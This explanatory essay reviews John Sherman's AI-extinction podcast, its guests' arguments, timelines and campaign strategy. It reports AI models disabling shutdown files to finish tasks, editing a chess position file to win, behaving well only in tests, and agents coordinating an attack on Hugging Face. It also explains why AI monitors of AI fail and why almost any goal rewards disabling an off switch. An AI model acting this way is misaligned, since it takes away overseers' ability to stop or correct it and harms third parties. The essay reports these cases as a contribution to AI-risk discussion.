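Ladish, who used to work at Anthropic, told Sherman in June 2026 that engineers there and at its competitors were increasingly uneasy. Six months earlier they had used AI to help them write code, but now they were running as many as twenty agents at a time and could barely keep up with the work. He thinks many of them sincerely want to get it right, but their companies reward speed. He mentioned Daniel Kokotajlo, who reportedly gave up a large amount of equity to speak freely and now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Ladish thinks most of the others stay in their jobs.

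An agent can write hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and no person reads them all. Ladish doesn't read everything his own agents produce. People therefore rely on AI to check AI. Ladish considers this fine when little is at stake, but not for alignment research or critical infrastructure, especially when the agents are better hackers than the people watching them. Extra checkers also help much less when their mistakes aren't independent, since three copies of the same model may all miss the same fault. In 2024, Buck Shlegeris discussed with Sherman the related question of whether companies could use AI models safely before anyone solves alignment.

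Ladish's organisation, Palisade Research, has found that some models resist shutdown even when clearly instructed to allow it. He nevertheless gave Sherman reasons for hope. Interpretability has made real progress, though not nearly enough. Researchers can now sometimes detect that a model is considering whether it is in a test, even when it doesn't mention this in its output. This can help them catch models that behave well only in tests.

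Ladish's other technical reason is that current models don't yet seem to have strong long-term goals, which leaves a narrow window for the hard work. A few weeks later, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents built a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. None of this required plans lasting more than a few days, so it is consistent with Ladish's view. But it suggests that agents can do serious harm before they have long-term goals, so the window may be less safe than it sounds.

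### Possibility, time and remedy

| Guest | Is safe superintelligence technically possible? | How long is left? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Yes, with a new kind of AI that is provably beneficial | Sets a condition instead of a date | Law: proof of safety, and liability |
| Aguirre | Not with present methods; perhaps later, with strong guarantees | "In years, not decades", as of 2025 | A halt at fixed compute limits, plus liability and licensing |
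| Krueger | Doubts that current alignment work is adequate | Less than five years from February 2026 | A halt to the race, with governments enforcing it |
| Ladish | Leaves it open; progress is real but far too small | A narrow window before models acquire strong long-term goals | Research, and coordination between developers |

Russell and Aguirre differ less on the technical question than in their remedies. Like Russell, Aguirre hopes for mathematical proof, beginning with simple properties such as whether a person can shut a program down. He would let countries raise the caps if developers could provide such guarantees. Until someone produces a proof, Russell's rule, Aguirre's caps and Yampolskiy's ban would all forbid superintelligence, so their disagreement over whether it can ever be safe would make no practical difference before then.

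The time left is a more pressing concern. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Krueger's limit of early 2031 is a deadline for changing course, not a prediction of when such systems will arrive. If the forecast is right, that deadline is probably too generous, because AI would be doing the research for most of the time left before it.

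The forecast rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, which is weak evidence for such a precise date. Jon Billow, whose firm installs electrical equipment in data centres, gave Sherman a reason to expect delay. According to the show notes from May 2026, he sees long waits for power equipment and estimates the gap between the industry's plans and reality at five to seven years. The delay would help only if dangerous systems need data centres that don't exist yet.

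Laws are also slow. Aguirre points out that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. On the same schedule, a law proposed in December 2026 would take effect in mid-2030. That is just before Krueger's deadline, but at least two and a half years after the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best researchers. If the project's forecast is even roughly right, the fastest measures matter most. These are the immediate pause on the largest training runs that Aguirre wants the White House to request, and the agreement to stop together that Russell believes the companies would accept.

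## How Sherman explains the arguments, and who disputed them

Governments are more likely to act quickly if voters are worried, and Sherman wants families to talk about extinction at home. When he joined the Center for AI Safety, he described the danger in a way few researchers would: "it is quite literally your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered." He has changed how he conveys this over three years, and several guests have told him he has the wrong message.

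### Clips, mothers and a show of hands

Sherman explained alignment in the second episode, in November 2023. In the notes on Play Podcasts, he writes that AI's makers have no clue how to align it with human goals and values: "You know, stuff like, don't kill humans." The example makes an abstract term easy to grasp. But he also treats alignment and control as the same problem in the notes, although researchers such as Shlegeris hope to control AI before anyone can align it. A week later, Sherman explained interpretability with clips of researchers, so listeners heard about the "black box" from people who study it.

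In his December 2023 episode on the Toronto debate held that June, Sherman renamed the sides "Team Save Us" and "Team Kill Us", and acknowledged in the notes that the names were his. LeCun and Mitchell had argued that AI is not an extinction risk, so calling them "Team Kill Us" is unfair. By using these names, Sherman also tells listeners whom to support before they have heard either side.

The following week he asked a group of mothers what they thought. In his notes, he complains that "30-something tech dudes" believe they have permission to gamble with other people's children. This argument about consent is one of his best because it doesn't depend on a high p(doom). A company ought to ask everyone before exposing them to even a 1% chance of death. Sherman has also interviewed a truck driver, and he often asks experts about family life. He and Aguirre discussed how to raise children for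 an uncertain future. In January 2025 he talked to Tara Steele, who runs the Safe AI for Children Alliance, about deepfakes and extinction.

Sherman also likes to compare p(doom) figures. His own was 75% at the start of the 2024 debate between Yampolskiy and Shapira, and 75–80% in April 2026. By September 2026 it was about 70%, after a high of 85%, according to the notes on Play Podcasts. It fell in the week when the Anthropic researcher's resignation alarmed Congress, presumably because lawmakers were at last paying attention. The change is modest, from odds of 5.7 to 1 down to 2.3 to 1. The figures also aren't all comparable, because in April he was estimating the chance of catastrophe within two to five years, and in September the chance that AI would kill him personally. VandeHei put his own chance of dying that way below 50%, partly because he is temperamentally an optimist.

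That same week, Sherman asked about 40 people at an advertising panel whether they would throw AI "back in the river" and return to life without it. All of them used it every day, yet by his account nearly everyone raised a hand. The show of hands is weak evidence of what they would actually give up, since it committed them to nothing and they could all see how their colleagues voted.

### Checking the facts

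According to the early notes, the show is neither journalism nor opinion; it "simply strings together the existing facts" and underscores the "probable outcome, the end of all life on earth". That outcome is a forecast, so the show did contain opinion. The forecast also goes beyond human extinction, which other species could survive.

By September 2026 the notes included lists of sources and fact checks of some claims that came up on air. Andrew Yang, the former US presidential candidate, had said on CNBC that escaped AI agents had planted self-replicating code "all over the internet". He had heard this from the head of an AI lab, whom he did not name. Yampolskiy told Sherman that he hadn't looked into the claim. He doubted that live agents were hiding online but thought they had probably left messages. According to the notes, Cherry Creek News checked Yang's claim and found that the agents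 had left a few traces on public sites, including an access token, but had replicated themselves only inside their own infrastructure.

The notes for an episode with David Senter, a Texas farmer, are equally careful. They include warnings that nobody could find the text of a resolution he described, and that reports of stillborn cattle near data centres are anecdotal. This care is recent, since notes from five days earlier repeated figures a campaigner had given from memory, including 84 fires at one Amazon data centre, with no source list. The feed's description hasn't been checked in the same way, and still includes the claim about "2-10 years".

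### The curiosity argument

When Sherman interviewed the Virginia data centre campaigner Elena Schlossberg in May 2026, he told her that AI companies and leading scientists consider extinction from AI possible, and that developers admit they don't fully understand their own systems. He argued that something designed to learn and explore won't stay inside the limits people set once it is far more intelligent than they are. Schlossberg had not heard the extinction risk explained this way before. Sherman had put the same idea to the filmmaker Daniel Roher a month earlier. He sees curiosity as central to intelligence, so he asked Roher why a vastly more intelligent system would put up with human control.

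The argument depends on three assumptions: a more intelligent system will also be more curious, its curiosity will lead it past its limits, and people will be unable to stop it. Yampolskiy's point about the gap in ability supports the third. The first is much weaker, because an ability like intelligence doesn't have to come with a motive like curiosity. A chess program can beat anyone without wanting to learn about anything else. Engineers can make a program act curious by rewarding it for reaching situations it can't yet predict, but they can also choose not to.

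When Elon Musk launched his company xAI in July 2023, he argued that a maximally curious AI would want to keep humanity, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. Sherman also starts from the premise of a curious superintelligence but reaches the opposite conclusion.

Researchers usually argue from goals instead. Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and later the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on, gain resources and stop people from changing the goal. Suppose finishing a task is worth V to a system, disabling its off switch would reduce that value by c, and there is otherwise a probability q that someone will switch it off before it finishes. The system gains by disabling the switch whenever qV is greater than c. If V is 100 and q is 0.1, it gains whenever c is below 10. The calculation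 is the same for curing cancer and filing invoices.

Another example shows why the argument covers *almost any* goal. Suppose a system has ten possible outcomes. One is being switched off, and the system can reach the other nine only by staying on. If it is equally likely to prefer any of the ten, it has a reason to stay on in nine cases out of ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result for certain kinds of environment in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). The weak point is the assumption that every goal is equally likely. Developers don't choose goals at random, and they can train a system to accept being switched off, though the training may fail.

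The experiments that Ladish described in June 2026 fit this argument better than they fit Sherman's. His team gave AI models maths problems on a virtual computer, then warned them that the machine was about to shut down. Models found the file that controlled the shutdown and disabled it so they could finish. In an earlier test, models playing chess against a much stronger program edited the file that stored the position. The models' training explains this better than curiosity does. Developers had trained them by trial and error on tasks a computer can grade, which rewards finishing the task by whatever method works.

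Sherman's version is easier to picture because most people have met a curious child. But it makes the danger seem to depend on AI having a mind like ours. Schlossberg, who has worked as a school counsellor, replied that intelligence includes self-awareness and that she doesn't think current models have it. Her objection doesn't apply to the argument from goals, because a system doesn't need self-awareness to disable a switch.

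She did accept that AI could end humanity in another way, if people relied on systems whose mistakes might be so fast and widespread that they set off something irreversible. She compared this to *WarGames*, the film in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war, rather than to *The Terminator*. It could happen without superintelligence if a government carelessly gave an unreliable system enough power. This danger is probably a better place to start with a sceptical listener, though it supports keeping AI away from nuclear weapons more directly than it supports a ban on superintelligence.

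Roher replied to Sherman that such a system might equally become a benevolent guide. That is a fair answer to the curiosity argument, since anyone who imagines a machine with human curiosity can also imagine one with human kindness. It is weaker against the argument from goals, because developers would have to succeed in making the system kind. Even a kind system might resist being switched off if it expected people to be worse off without it, so people might be happy under Roher's guide but would not control it.

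Soares is just as blunt without relying on curiosity. When the host of the Clearer Thinking podcast asked him whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, he said that building it soon, with anything like today's methods and understanding, "would be a death sentence". His answer doesn't require listeners to imagine the machine's goals, and it allows that better methods could change the outcome.

### Torres, Faggella and Tarifi

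Émile Torres opposes the race to AGI but blames the AI safety movement for encouraging it. Hastings-Woodhouse's 2024 podcast *Émile P. Torres and I discuss where we agree and disagree* covers why Torres rejects both the "doomers" and the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru trace both groups to the same family of ideas. These include transhumanism, the hope that technology will turn people into something better than human, and longtermism, the view that the far future has great moral weight. On this view, many people in both groups want a similar posthuman future and disagree mainly about how to reach it safely.

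Torres also distinguishes between humanity dying out without successors and humanity disappearing after creating them. Some people who warn about extinction would accept humans being replaced by the right kind of machine, though the mothers on Sherman's show presumably would not.

People with strange hopes for the future can still be right to warn of a danger, but their hopes are a good reason to ask them what future they want. Torres has come uncomfortably close to sharing the hope of Russell's unnamed executive that a disaster might help. In Case Western Reserve University's *Inamori Center's Émile Torres warns about tech billionaires' ideologies* (2025), Torres suggests that mass unemployment or another disaster caused by technology companies "could finally galvanize people to push back".

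In his essay *A Worthy Successor*, Daniel Faggella openly hopes for a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and to keep developing new abilities. He reasons that humanity won't last forever, so people should make sure that whatever follows is worth having. He also fears that a careless race could produce an unconscious machine that replaces people. But nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness, so people could hand over the future to such a machine. His plan also faces the mothers' objection, since even a worthy successor would need the consent of the people it replaced.

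Jad Tarifi is the most optimistic of the three. He once led Google's first generative AI team and now runs Integral AI, which in December 2025 announced what it called the first AGI-capable model. The company defines AGI as a system that teaches itself new skills without catastrophic side effects, using no more energy than a person would need to learn the same thing. Tarifi deserves credit for including safety in the definition, but a robot that learns safely can still do harm later if its owner misuses it or its goals are wrong.

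His forecast of trillions of robots by 2035 is also hard to believe. Two trillion would be more than 200 for every person on Earth. Building them in ten years would mean making 200 billion a year, over a hundred times the number of smartphones now sold annually. That would be possible only if robots built most of the other robots.

### Extinction or jobs

In October 2024, in Consistently Candid's *John Sherman on the psychological experience of learning about x-risk*, Sherman discussed which messages the AI safety community should use. His own guests later pressed him on this question. The journalist Jacob Ward told him in December 2025 that people were losing the habit of making their own decisions, and that talking only about extinction puts the public off. A month later Maxime Fournes, the new head of PauseAI Global, argued that job losses and harm to young people could lead the public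 to think about the larger danger.

In March 2026, at a gathering of Pause AI volunteers in Brussels, Sherman debated Max Winga of the campaign group ControlAI on whether campaigners should open with present harms or extinction. The notes on Play Podcasts don't identify who took which side, but Sherman probably argued for present harms, even though his podcast is "solely" about extinction. He had come round to Sparber's view that campaigners should make unsafe AI bad for business. Winga had given a speech called "A Stark Warning About Extinction", and ControlAI campaigns directly against superintelligence.

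Sherman was frustrated that about 80% of the public agreed with the movement but almost nobody turned up. Agreeing in a poll takes little effort, however. Noah C. Wilson, writing on an effective altruism forum, cites a finding that 72% of adults worry little or not at all about AI risks. Both figures can be true, because people can oppose superintelligence and still hardly ever think about it.

Two weeks after the Brussels episode, Philip Trippenbach, strategy director of the Seismic Foundation, a group of communications professionals who work on AI risk, said on the show that Google searches about AI and extinction had fallen behind searches about AI and jobs, children or suicide. He suggested that "this isn't fair" might be a stronger message than "we're all going to die". That same week, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*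 (2026) described a public that had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's parties. But people may search for news about jobs because they can do something with it, and search data can't show which message would change their minds.

Better evidence comes from the three experiments in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. Critics fear that talk of extinction will draw attention away from other problems. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes extinction as a scenario that "dwarfs the significance of all other problems". The results don't support this fear,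 though a few headlines can't reproduce years of news coverage.

In a pilot study, Wilson tested a longer message, a three-minute article about superintelligence. After reading it, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risk, and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation. Some may have guessed which answer he wanted, and the effect may not have lasted. Still, Sherman has little reason to stop talking about extinction. Getting people to act is harder, and neither study measured whether anyone went to a meeting or called a politician.

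Blunt language can also be costly for the speaker, if dirk's second-hand account of why Sherman lost his job is right.

### How many people listen

When the Center for AI Safety hired Sherman in May 2025, it said the show had more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers. The notes for Leahy's interview six months earlier list 3,893 views, which Sherman's team apparently copied from YouTube within a week of the upload.

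The comparison is rough, because the channel may have grown quickly in between and the video probably gained more views. But the subscriber count doesn't reliably show how many people hear an interview. In June 2025 Sherman told donors on Play Podcasts that every cent went towards "getting more viewers to this channel", which suggests he was paying for advertising. People who subscribe because of an advert may never come back. A year later, the show's page on Apple Podcasts had nine ratings, although Apple counts each country separately.

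### The turn to data centres

In 2026 Sherman began to interview people whose campaigns were already drawing crowds. After Schlossberg, he interviewed a retired emergency manager from Round Rock, Texas, who talked about battery fires, and then Senter, who was worried about wells running dry. An August poll of more than 2,000 registered voters found that three-quarters didn't want a data centre near their home, up from about 43% a year earlier. Sherman thinks these campaigns can overcome people's sense of powerlessness, because residents have stopped projects by some of the world's largest companies.

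Schlossberg wants to slow the industry by making it pay its own costs. Her group showed that 97% of the power from one proposed transmission line would go to Amazon, and the group won after four years. She argues that companies build more than they need when the public pays for their infrastructure. Her method could slow AI without anyone having to believe in superintelligence. It also gives Sherman a new audience. When he asked how ten minutes on extinction would be received at one of her meetings, she was encouraging.

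But the campaigners' demands are different from his. A company could satisfy many of them by paying its own power bills, using less water and keeping its batteries in a separate fireproof building, and still train a superintelligence at the site. People who don't want a data centre near their home may not mind one in another state. Local campaigns could still delay more dangerous systems, as Billow's equipment shortages might, but only while those systems need new data centres.
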